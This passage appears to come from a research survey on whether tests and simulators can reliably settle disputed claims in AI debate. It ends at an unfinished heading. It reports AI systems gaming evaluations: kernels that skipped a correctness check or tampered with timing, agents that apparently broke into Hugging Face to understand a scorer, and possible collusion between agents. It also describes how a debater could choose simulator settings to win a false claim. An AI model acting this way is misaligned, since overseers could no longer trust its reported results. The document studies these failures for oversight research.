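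The researchers dropped the project because the models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely, and Claude 3 Opus refused to mislead the judge or switched to the correct side. In the second pilot, the researchers gave each model a trace of the program and altered the dishonest side's trace to support the wrong output, but the models still made obvious mistakes. In consultancy, where a single adviser argued for a right or wrong answer picked at random, judges still chose correctly nine or ten times out of ten, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. The postmortem therefore treats the result as a failed test of debate, not as evidence against debate.

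Elasky and Nakasako got worse results from AI judges in February 2026, three months before their study with Goyal. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In the starkest comparison, two proposers each wrote a program, and the judge could pass both, one or neither. It passed 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. They concluded at the time that judges are too credulous and that, when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge assumes one must be right, even if both are wrong.

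In their later paper with Goyal, they attributed the 90% to faults in the tests and task descriptions. Both explanations may be partly true. The February experiment used a benchmark that they had already repaired after finding broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. But a later review of the original benchmark flagged problems in 646 tasks, so the first repair had probably missed many.

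In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let some debaters, but not the judge, use a calculator in debates on 100 school mathematics problems. Their score measures how much more the judge believes a model arguing for the true answer than one arguing for the false answer, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge who read no arguments 1.2, and consultancy 0.3 to 0.4. The calculator was meant to widen the gap between strong debaters and a weak judge, whereas a verifier is meant to narrow it. They left code execution to future work. None of these experiments shows how well debate works when the judge can run the disputed program.

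### Tests that reject correct programs

If tests decided a dispute, the verdict would be only as good as the tests, and even carefully checked tests can be badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An AI model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must then pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates for faults.

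Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company re-examined. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct patch need not have. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so the test crashed on any patch that fixed the bug but gave the function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked for fixes to two others. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

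A debater defending a correct patch would lose because of these false fails. Faulty tests also favour a debater that happens to know what they require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered, from the project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct patches makes a model fail, so tasks with such tests were much more likely to be selected. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. That is the minimum, and the audit doesn't show how much higher the true rate might be.

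Because the audit sampled tasks that were hard for a model, it would also mostly miss tests that are too lenient, since models pass those easily. To find false passes, an audit would have to start with the patches that passed and look for bugs in them.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, according to the news site NeuronFeed. The faults again included overly strict tests and overly vague descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied the repair from the project's record of past changes.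 A copied patch can be correct, but passing the tests with it isn't evidence that the model can repair the bug itself.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

Programmers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. Branch coverage counts how many of the possible outcomes of each decision in the program the tests reach. In the tree program, the check on small totals either rejects a request or lets it continue. With three points, the program correctly rejects a total of 2 and continues with a total of 5. Testing these two totals gives the check full branch coverage but misses the bug at 3. Coverage measures which code has run, so a suite can test both sides of a cutoff without detecting that the cutoff is in the wrong place.

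BigCodeBench, the benchmark that Elasky and Nakasako repaired, averages 5.6 tests per task and has a reported branch coverage of 99%. When Elasky and colleagues had AI models review all 1,140 tasks, the models flagged 243 cases in which the tests were so weak that a trivial or dummy program could pass. They also flagged 358 cases of tests that crashed or were impossible to pass, and 552 ambiguous descriptions. One task could have several faults. As a partial check, Elasky and colleagues compared the models' findings with ten faults that users had reported publicly, and the models had found nine.

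Debate can make faults in tests worse, because the critic gains by exploiting them. In one task, the description specified a series of dates including both the first and the last day, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. A critic could truthfully say that a program returning ten dates would fail, and so win even though the program followed the description. If the tests decide the winner, the real leaf claim is "this program passes the tests", and debaters will learn to argue about that.

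The 243 flags count tests that a dummy program could pass. They don't measure how often earnest but wrong programs pass, which is the false-pass rate that matters for training. The labels in the contest study may be wrong for the same reason. Its tests were meant to catch more wrong programs than the original contest tests did, but if a critic found a real bug that the tests missed, the study recorded the objection as false.

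## Robot policies compared in simulation and on hardware

A robot *policy* is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" into movements of a robot's arm. If two debaters disagree about whether policy A succeeds more often than policy B, a verifier can run both policies in a simulator or on a real robot. Researchers who have run the same policies in both settings can count how often the worse policy did better in simulation. This makes simulators easier to check than hidden tests, because researchers often have no better test to reveal a bug that a hidden test missed. Nobody in the studies below was trying to exploit the simulator's flaws, so a simulator that was accurate in them could still be inaccurate for a policy trained to exploit those flaws.

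### Measuring agreement

The success rates in this table are invented.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 45% |

Simulator 1's success rates are off by at least 30 points for every policy, but it ranks the policies correctly. Its results would support the true claim "A succeeds more often than B" but contradict the true claim "A succeeds more than half the time". Simulator 2 is within 10 points of every real rate but wrongly ranks B above A. Real simulators can behave like Simulator 1. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies stored a marker in 48%, 60% and 32% of real attempts and in 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones, so the simulator ranked them correctly despite underestimating every rate.

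The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation *r*, which equals 1 when simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Simulator 1 scores 0.98 and Simulator 2 scores 0.92, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right winner. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If *R<sub>i</sub>* and *S<sub>i</sub>* are the real and simulated success rates of policy *i*, and there are *N* policies, then

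$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the two policies rank in a different order in simulation than on the robot, and 0 if the order is the same. Each policy therefore contributes the largest real gap among its pairs that are in the wrong order in simulation. Simulator 1 scores a perfect 0. In Simulator 2, A and B each contribute 0.10 and C contributes 0, for an average of 0.067.

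Weighting ranking mistakes by the size of the gap makes sense for an engineer choosing a policy to develop, because picking one with a 79% success rate over one with 80% does little harm. But a debate verdict is either right or wrong, so the number of pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order matters too.

### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robots, to test policies that had learned from real robot data. Its physics engine calculates how objects move and collide in steps of about two milliseconds. The researchers adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed the real arm's recorded path, and placed photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects. They compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 trials. On the main tasks for the Google robot, the average correlation was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056.

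These averages hide some mismatches in ranking. The three best policies at picking up a Coke can succeeded in 92.0%, 90.7% and 85.3% of real attempts. In the simulator they scored 71.0%, 78.7% and 85.7%, the reverse order, yet the correlation for this task was 0.98 and the MMRV 0.031. The simulator may not have caused the mismatch, because each policy had 75 real attempts, too few to rule out chance as the source of the real differences.

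The published success rates for six policies on four tasks with the Google robot give 58 pairs in which one policy did better than the other in reality. SIMPLER got five wrong. It was wrong in three of the eight pairs where the real gap was under 10 percentage points, and in two of the 50 where the gap was larger. Debaters are more likely to argue over close pairs, so the overall error rate of 9% is probably too low for a debate. In one serious error, a policy called Octo-Base succeeded at moving one object near another 35% of the time on the real robot and a barely trained policy 2%, but in simulation their success rates were 4% and 5%.

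Errors in the simulated weight and friction had little effect. Li and colleagues varied the mass of the can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper eightfold, and the MMRV stayed at 0.031. However, they had chosen mostly rigid objects because physics engines handle those well. The arm's appearance mattered more. Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected versions. This suggested that the policy also depended on the arm's appearance on hardware, so the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0%, while that of another policy, RT-1-X, fell from 76% to 52%.

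SIMPLER runs about seven times as fast as real trials, although someone has to build each simulated scene first. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a real robot station that runs its own trials, and the station's results matched human-run trials better than SIMPLER's did.

### A video model in place of physics

Matching a physics simulator's images to reality can take months of expert work. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, replaced the physics engine with Veo 2, a Google DeepMind model that normally makes videos from text. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate images of what would happen next from the current camera images and the arm's planned movements. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and this continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or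 failure.

The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

They also edited the starting images and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates, but over only a handful of conditions. It was harder to tell which policy was best with unfamiliar objects, because all five policies tested did badly. The model also simulated contact with small objects poorly. In one video, an object appeared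 from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one.

The video model was also useful for finding dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A debater could likewise use a simulator to find a counterexample, then check it with one real run. This works even if the simulator's success rates are wrong, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

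Later video simulators reportedly match real-world results even more closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, using 100 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. But a video model can rank policies well without showing how they fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven such models and found that all were poor at predicting how policies compare at particular stages of a task. When a change in the scene altered a policy's success rate, 95% of the models' predictions understated the effect.

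### Three simulators against the same robot

A simulator's developers usually choose the tasks on which they test it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is more informative because it compares three existing simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, with the same real robot. Five vision-language-action (VLA) policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change, in 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

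Five policies form ten pairs. The table shows how many pairs each simulator put in the wrong order, counted from the study's published rankings.

| Simulator | Altered appearance | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 40 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 of 40 |
| SIMPLER | 2 | 4 | 4 | not tested | 10 of 30 |

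Random guessing would get about half the pairs wrong. If a judge had no idea which of two policies was better, a result from REALM would justify about 78% confidence that the policy it ranked higher was better. SIMPLER did much worse than in its developers' own study, perhaps because the robot was different and none of the five policies was barely trained. Including a barely trained policy would have made some comparisons easy.

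Some of the apparent errors may come from the real trials. The study ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, so each policy's place in a ranking is based on about 45. With so few trials, the scores of two equally good policies can easily differ by 10 points.

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by moved objects. In simulation, REALM reproduced this order, whereas VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of moving objects.

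Training the policies on a few demonstrations inside REALM improved the simulator's rankings. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is exactly right, rose from 0.70 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt a policy most than it was with no extra training. A verifier would need results from real robots to find the best number of demonstrations. A debater could also reasonably object that the verifier was testing altered versions of the policies in dispute.

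### Contact, friction and safety violations

Many of the simulators' errors occur when the robot touches something. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a policy called GR00T N1.7 put an object in a bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts but only three out of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. Across all tasks, the simulator overstated success by 9 to 31 points, depending on the policy. That variation of up to 22 points could reverse a close comparison between policies, although *SO-101 Bench* reports that comparisons generally carried over to the real robot.

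*PGDG* (2026) reports a similar problem with a cardboard box, which the simulator modeled as rigid. The real box gave way slightly at the surface and edges, so it slipped in the robot's grip. The simulator still correctly predicted which of two ways of preparing training data would work better on all four tasks, with 40 real trials for each.

A simulator can predict how often a robot policy will succeed but fail to predict how often it will behave unsafely. *MANIGUARD* (2026) measured how often three policies completed a task and how often they broke a safety rule in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials per policy in each setting. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.09 for safety violations. In six cases the simulator ranked one policy above another on violations, and the real trials gave the same order in only two of them.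 The simulator could show that a policy was capable of some unsafe behaviour, but not how often it would happen on the robot. GR00T N1.6, for example, knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in the simulator and on the robot.

### Verification and validation

Engineers deciding whether to trust a simulation check both that the program solves its equations correctly (*verification*) and that those equations are the right ones for the intended use (*validation*). A simulator that treats cardboard as rigid may solve its equations correctly and still fail validation for tasks in which a box can slip.

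*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a verification failure in a popular benchmark. After a policy placed a can in a basket, the simulator threw the can out at up to 22 metres per second. A badly chosen numerical threshold for very small triangles had caused the physics engine to report an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket wall when they weren't touching. The official scores on this task were 74% for one policy and 80% for another. Replaying the same actions without the ejections changed the scores to 81% and 75%, reversing the policies' ranking. The second policy had only 20 trials, so neither lead is reliable. Two servers checking each other's work would have missed the error because both would have run the same faulty engine.

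A verification error like this can be fixed once someone finds it. With a smaller threshold, one policy's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and the ranking of five policies followed their ranking on a real robot. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify a simulation with high confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle.

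Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, call verification and validation impossible for models of natural systems. By verification they mean showing that a model is true, not just that a program solves its equations. They argue that natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always affect the result. A kitchen where a robot works is also open in this sense, since the robot's gripper wears down and someone may move the lamp.

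Oreskes and colleagues also argue from logic that correct predictions don't prove a model is true, because a different model might have made the same ones. In their view, agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model, and its predictions always remain open to question. In SIMPLER, for example, simulated cans of 10 and 80 grams led to equally accurate rankings, so the rankings can't show which mass is right.

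The usual reply is that a simulation needs to be valid only for a stated purpose and range of conditions. A simulator can help decide whether policy A beats policy B at moving rigid objects on a particular robot if it has usually picked the right policy in similar comparisons, even if it doesn't model the kitchen accurately. The judge can use its past errors to decide how much weight to give its next result. This seems right for a bounded claim, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to decide which comparisons are similar, and debaters can disagree about whether a box that gives way slightly counts as rigid.

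*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a small number of trials both in simulation and on the robot to measure the simulator's bias, then corrects a much larger number of simulated results for that bias. The method needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to reach the same precision. The size of the reduction depends on how well simulated results correlate with hardware results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a case with low correlation in which extra simulated trials added no precision.

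## Optimizers and agents that exploit flaws in simulators

A simulator can rank ordinary robot policies well, but if someone searches thousands of candidates for the highest simulated score, the winner can still be the wrong one. The search favours both good candidates and those whose simulated scores are too high, and the score alone can't distinguish them. In a debate, a debater would do the searching, looking for a simulation that supports its claim.

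### How searching magnifies errors

Suppose a debater simulates 1,000 designs and presents the one with the highest score. Each score is the design's true quality *q* plus the simulator's error *e*. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and the errors average zero. The score of a randomly picked design is therefore as likely to be too low as too high.

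The scores have a standard deviation of √2σ, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore about 4.6σ above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so each accounts for half of that:

$$E[e \mid \text{best of } 1{,}000] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}} \times 3.24 = \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{2}}\,\sigma \approx 2.3\,\sigma.$$

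The winner is good, since its quality is also about 2.3σ above average. But its score makes it look twice as far above average as it is, so a leaf claim such as "this design produces at least 50 watts" could easily pass when it is false. The expected error is 1.1σ with ten candidates and 3.4σ with a million. With a better simulator, whose errors are spread a third as widely as quality, the expected error with 1,000 candidates is only about 0.3 standard deviations of quality.

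Rare bugs do more damage than ordinary errors. Suppose one design in 1,000 also triggers a bug that adds 10σ to its score. The correlation between score and quality falls only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a validation study of 50 designs would have only a 5% chance of including one that triggers the bug. But a set of 1,000 designs has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and such a design would almost certainly get the highest score, even though on average it would be hardly better than a design picked at random.

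Most optimizers create new candidates by modifying the best ones so far, so if a candidate gains a little from a flaw in the simulator, its successors may gain more. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a review of drug design, notes that a flawed score does fairly limited harm when chemists use it to rank finished molecules, but more when a program designs molecules to maximise it.

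### Impossible physics

Researchers who breed simulated creatures have known for decades that the creatures can evolve to exploit flaws in the simulator. Their programs keep the highest-scoring creatures, make altered copies and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about the results. In the 1990s Karl Sims bred swimming creatures in a simulator that calculated motion with Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each small time step. The errors were harmless in slow motion but built up in fast motion, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts and swim at high speed using energy that the errors added. In a later project on soft robots, the simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved that sank into the ground between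 steps and moved along when the simulator corrected this by pushing them back out.

Optimizers can also exploit the way a simulator stores numbers. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to stop aircraft gently on a carrier deck, and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. Some controllers had produced a force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

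Fixing one flaw in a simulator may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and had a well-tested model of the forces between them. His search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Lehman and his co-authors chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such exploits happen.

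In a recent example, *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write programs that arrange solar panels in three dimensions above a flat roof. A simulator calculated how much energy each arrangement would collect on one June day in Boston, tracing rays towards the sun every six minutes to find the shaded parts. The model then tried to improve on the best programs.

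The search soon produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of the panels hung in mid-air. The simulator calculated light but had no rule that a panel needs support, which was a failure of validation. The researchers added a rule that every panel must connect to the ground, directly or through other panels. The next high-scoring designs used stacked panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. Through a failure of verification, the simulator missed shadows between surfaces very close together, so several panels could collect the same sunlight.

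Google's coding agent Antigravity, working with a human expert, found both flaws and wrote the patches. Among designs with the same panel area as an open cube from a 2012 study, the best one after the patches collected 2.9% more energy than the cube. Brenner and colleagues checked the later designs with the same kind of inspection, so a subtler flaw could still account for some of that small gain.

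Simulators that learn from recordings have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, recounts an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. In some early runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from ever shooting, which doesn't work in the real game. The video models researchers now use to test robot policies could fail the same way if someone trained a policy against them.

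### Flaws in the scoring code

An optimizer can also exploit the code around a test. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented a system that writes kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The disputed claim was that its kernels were correct and much faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The test ran each kernel, compared its output with PyTorch's and timed it. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and speed-ups on some operations exceeded 50 times.

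Within days, outsiders had failed to reproduce some of the speed-ups. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) credits a Twitter user with finding the flaw by examining the kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company admitting that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Kevin* (2025) explains a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used. The scoring code ran PyTorch's version just before the kernel, and the kernel could be given memory that still held the right answer. A kernel could therefore do only part of the work, finish early and still pass. Running the kernel before PyTorch's version removed the problem.

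Sakana then built a stricter benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It tests each kernel from several starting states and on several input sizes, and times it in more than one way. The researchers also ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the old tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times over all 200, but 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with exploitable faults. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. A few such results can greatly raise an average while barely changing the median, so the flaw probably undermined the largest claims most.

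Checking a kernel takes little time. Lange and colleagues put it at a minute or more, mostly to compile the code. Finding out that the check is faulty is harder, and in Sakana's case the fault was found by an outsider who had a reason to look.

Later benchmarks give some idea of how common these exploits are. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, 14.5% of those submitted by AI agents, and this figure excludes any exploits that the checks missed. The most common exploit was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required, followed by tampering with the functions that measure running time. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that automatically re-checks each run's new best result. This is sensible because an error that inflates a result makes it more likely to be selected as the best. Of the results the system checked, 95.9% held up and 1.8% did not.

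AI agents may also look for the scoring code. In an August report for the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer.

### Overrated molecules

In drug design, a debate might depend on whether a new molecule binds to a certain protein. Making and testing the molecule takes far longer than running a program, so chemists start with computer predictions. Docking programs, for example, simulate how a molecule fits into a protein and score how tightly it should bind.

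*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) includes a deliberate demonstration that a program maximising only the docking score produces greasy, carbon-rich molecules. Molecules of this kind stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, so they would make bad drugs. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes a similar exploit, in which a program adds long, floppy chains to a molecule. The chains raise the score by touching more of the protein, but they make the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells.

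Prediction models trained on known molecules go wrong for a different reason, which is that they have no data on molecules unlike those in their training data. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, searched for drugs that block EGFR, a protein that many cancer treatments target. They used three models to predict how strongly a molecule blocks EGFR, how stable it is in the body and how well it crosses cell membranes. When the search was unrestricted, the predicted values rose, but the molecules drifted far from the training data and looked nothing like known EGFR drugs.

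Yoshizawa and colleagues then gave a score of zero to any molecule that was too different from a model's training data. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two molecules share all the chemical features on a standard list. Their program set the minimum similarity at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43 for the three models. Under these limits, the search produced molecules with the characteristic core of known EGFR drugs, and one that was already an approved drug. The resemblance to known drugs is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence that the other molecules work. The limits would also exclude a good drug of a new type, which is a false fail. In a debate, such a rule would favour whichever side defended the more familiar molecule.

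### An invented dispute about a swaying mast

A debater wouldn't need to break a simulator to misuse it, since ordinary settings can be enough. In this invented example, a gust pushes the top of a mast 10 centimetres sideways and then stops. Alice claims that the mast will be swaying by less than 2 centimetres a minute later, and Bob denies it. The mast sways about once every three seconds, and friction reduces each sway by about 12%. If *x* is the position of the top, the equation of motion is

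$$\ddot{x} = -4x - 0.08\,\dot{x}.$$

The exact solution gives a sway of 0.9 centimetres after a minute, so Alice is right. But Bob chooses the simulation, and he picks Euler's method with a time step of 25 milliseconds. That sounds careful, since it divides each sway into more than 120 steps. In each step of *h* seconds, however, Euler's method multiplies the size of the sway by

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.08h + 4h^2}.$$

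The 0.08*h* term comes from friction and shrinks the sway, but the 4*h*² term is a numerical error that enlarges it. With any time step longer than 20 milliseconds, the error outweighs the friction and the simulated sway grows.

| Time step | Simulated sway after one minute |
|---|---|
| 25 milliseconds | 18 cm |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 4.1 cm |
| 6.25 milliseconds | 1.9 cm |
| 1 millisecond | 1.0 cm |
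| Exact solution | 0.9 cm |

Bob would win with either of the two longest steps. He has several other options as well:

- **Initial conditions:** he could start the mast with a larger push, or already moving.
- **Parameters:** he could assume a quarter of the friction, which gives a sway of 5.5 centimetres even with exact mathematics.
- **Resolution:** he could divide the mast into a few long segments that bend differently from the real one.
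- **Solver:** he picked Euler's method, although more accurate methods are standard.
- **The simulator itself:** he could choose a program that leaves out the cables that steady the mast, or write his own.

If the simulation includes random gusts, he could also search for a random seed that gives the result he wants, unless the rules stop either side from choosing the noise. A simulator written by a debater deserves particular suspicion. *WorldSolver* (2026) gave AI agents 168 tasks that required them to write the core of a physics simulation. The agents struggled to write code that ran, and struggled more to get the physics right. An honest debater could therefore lose because of a bug in its own simulator, and a dishonest one could pass off a deliberate error as a mistake.

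### When an opponent can expose the flaw

One defence is to let Alice ask for Bob's simulation to be rerun with half the time step. The result drops from 18 centimetres to 4.1, which would still give Bob the win, but such a large change shows that neither number is reliable. The verifier should keep halving the step until the answer stops changing. That takes a fraction of a second for the mast. In a three-dimensional simulation of airflow, halving the grid spacing creates eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so each refinement takes about 16 times as much computation. Bob could therefore choose a simulation that the verifier has barely enough computing power to run once.

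Alice can also check the result against conservation of energy. Nothing pushes the mast after the gust stops, so it can't gain energy, and a sway that grows from 10 to 18 centimetres must be an error. This check needs no second run, but it catches only gross violations. With the 12.5-millisecond step, the simulated mast loses energy far too slowly, so Bob's wrong answer would pass. *NeutronGym* (2026) has agents design neutron instruments, for which a conservation law limits how intense the beam can be. A score above that limit would reveal a fault in the simulator, even if an agent had hidden it cleverly.

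Her third option is a second simulator that uses a different method. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends checking docking scores against slower simulations of how the atoms move. *Mitigating Goodhart’s law in epitope-conditioned TCR generation using plug-and-play reward designs* combines several prediction models when designing immune receptors, so that the search can't exploit one model's bias. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. In the example with 1,000 designs, averaging two simulators with independent errors cuts the winner's expected error from 2.3σ to 1.3σ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's expected error falls only to 2.1σ. Models trained on the same data are likely to share many errors.

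Researchers have tried each of these checks in some form, but mostly as safeguards they set up themselves. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) comes closest to including an opponent, with one AI model looking for ways to cheat a benchmark and another repairing it. The solar-panel study also alternated between a search that found exploits and an agent that patched them, with help from a human expert. Neither study had rival debaters argue before a judge about whether a particular simulation was sound. So far, only argument supports the claim that an opponent who wants to win would reliably expose the flaw.

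Competition alone doesn't stop agents from exploiting flaws in a simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers learned to ride on boxes in a way that real physics wouldn't allow, and the hiders learned to push ramps through the walls. Each team exploited the physics engine against the other because neither could report the flaws to a referee. A debater can report such flaws, and has a reason to if exposing them wins the debate.

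That reason to point out a flaw disappears if both debaters benefit from it. If Alice and Bob defend rival solar designs that both rely on missing shadows, Alice may keep quiet because the correction would hurt her design more. A strictly zero-sum reward prevents both from gaining in the same debate, but it doesn't make the debater who would lose from the correction raise it. Dharna and colleagues also report a case that may be collusion. One agent set tasks for a partner and an opponent, and the task-setter and partner received more reward as the gap between the partner's and opponent's scores widened. The task-setter appeared to make the work easier for its partner and harder for the opponent, though the researchers never fully established how it told them apart. The rewards in that setup encouraged cooperation, which debate is supposed to avoid.

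Debaters also can't challenge a flaw that neither of them knows about. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested whether AI agents notice when their simulator lacks some of the relevant physics. Most agents, at their default settings, confidently reported wrong values for physical properties. Even those that diagnosed the problem neither designed experiments to avoid it nor discarded the data that the simulator couldn't fit. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 got the answers right at default settings, and the Claude 5.5 models did when they reasoned for longer. Debates between the strongest current systems may therefore catch flaws that debates between slightly older ones would miss, at least when the simulator lacks the kind of physics tested here.

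If every available simulator has the same flaw, Alice may know about it but be unable to prove it. Suppose the mast stands on soft ground, and every simulator treats its base as fixed. A smaller time step, an energy check and a second simulator would all support the wrong answer. To expose the flaw, someone would have to push the real mast and measure how it moves.

Physical tests can be exploited too. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved electronic circuits on real hardware to produce a steady signal, scoring each one on two-millisecond samples. Dharna and colleagues recount that one near-perfect scorer had become a radio receiver. Instead of generating its own signal, it picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, which happened to be stable enough over two milliseconds to score well. The researchers discovered this when they viewed the output on an oscilloscope, a different instrument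 from the one that produced the score.

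## Testing a hypothesis through a sequence of experiments with POPPER

A claim that has to pass several different tests is harder to fake than one that depends on a single test. But someone has to choose the tests, combine their results and decide when to stop. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of AI agents that does all three. It limits how often a false claim passes, but only under conditions that a debater could easily break.

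### How POPPER chooses and runs tests

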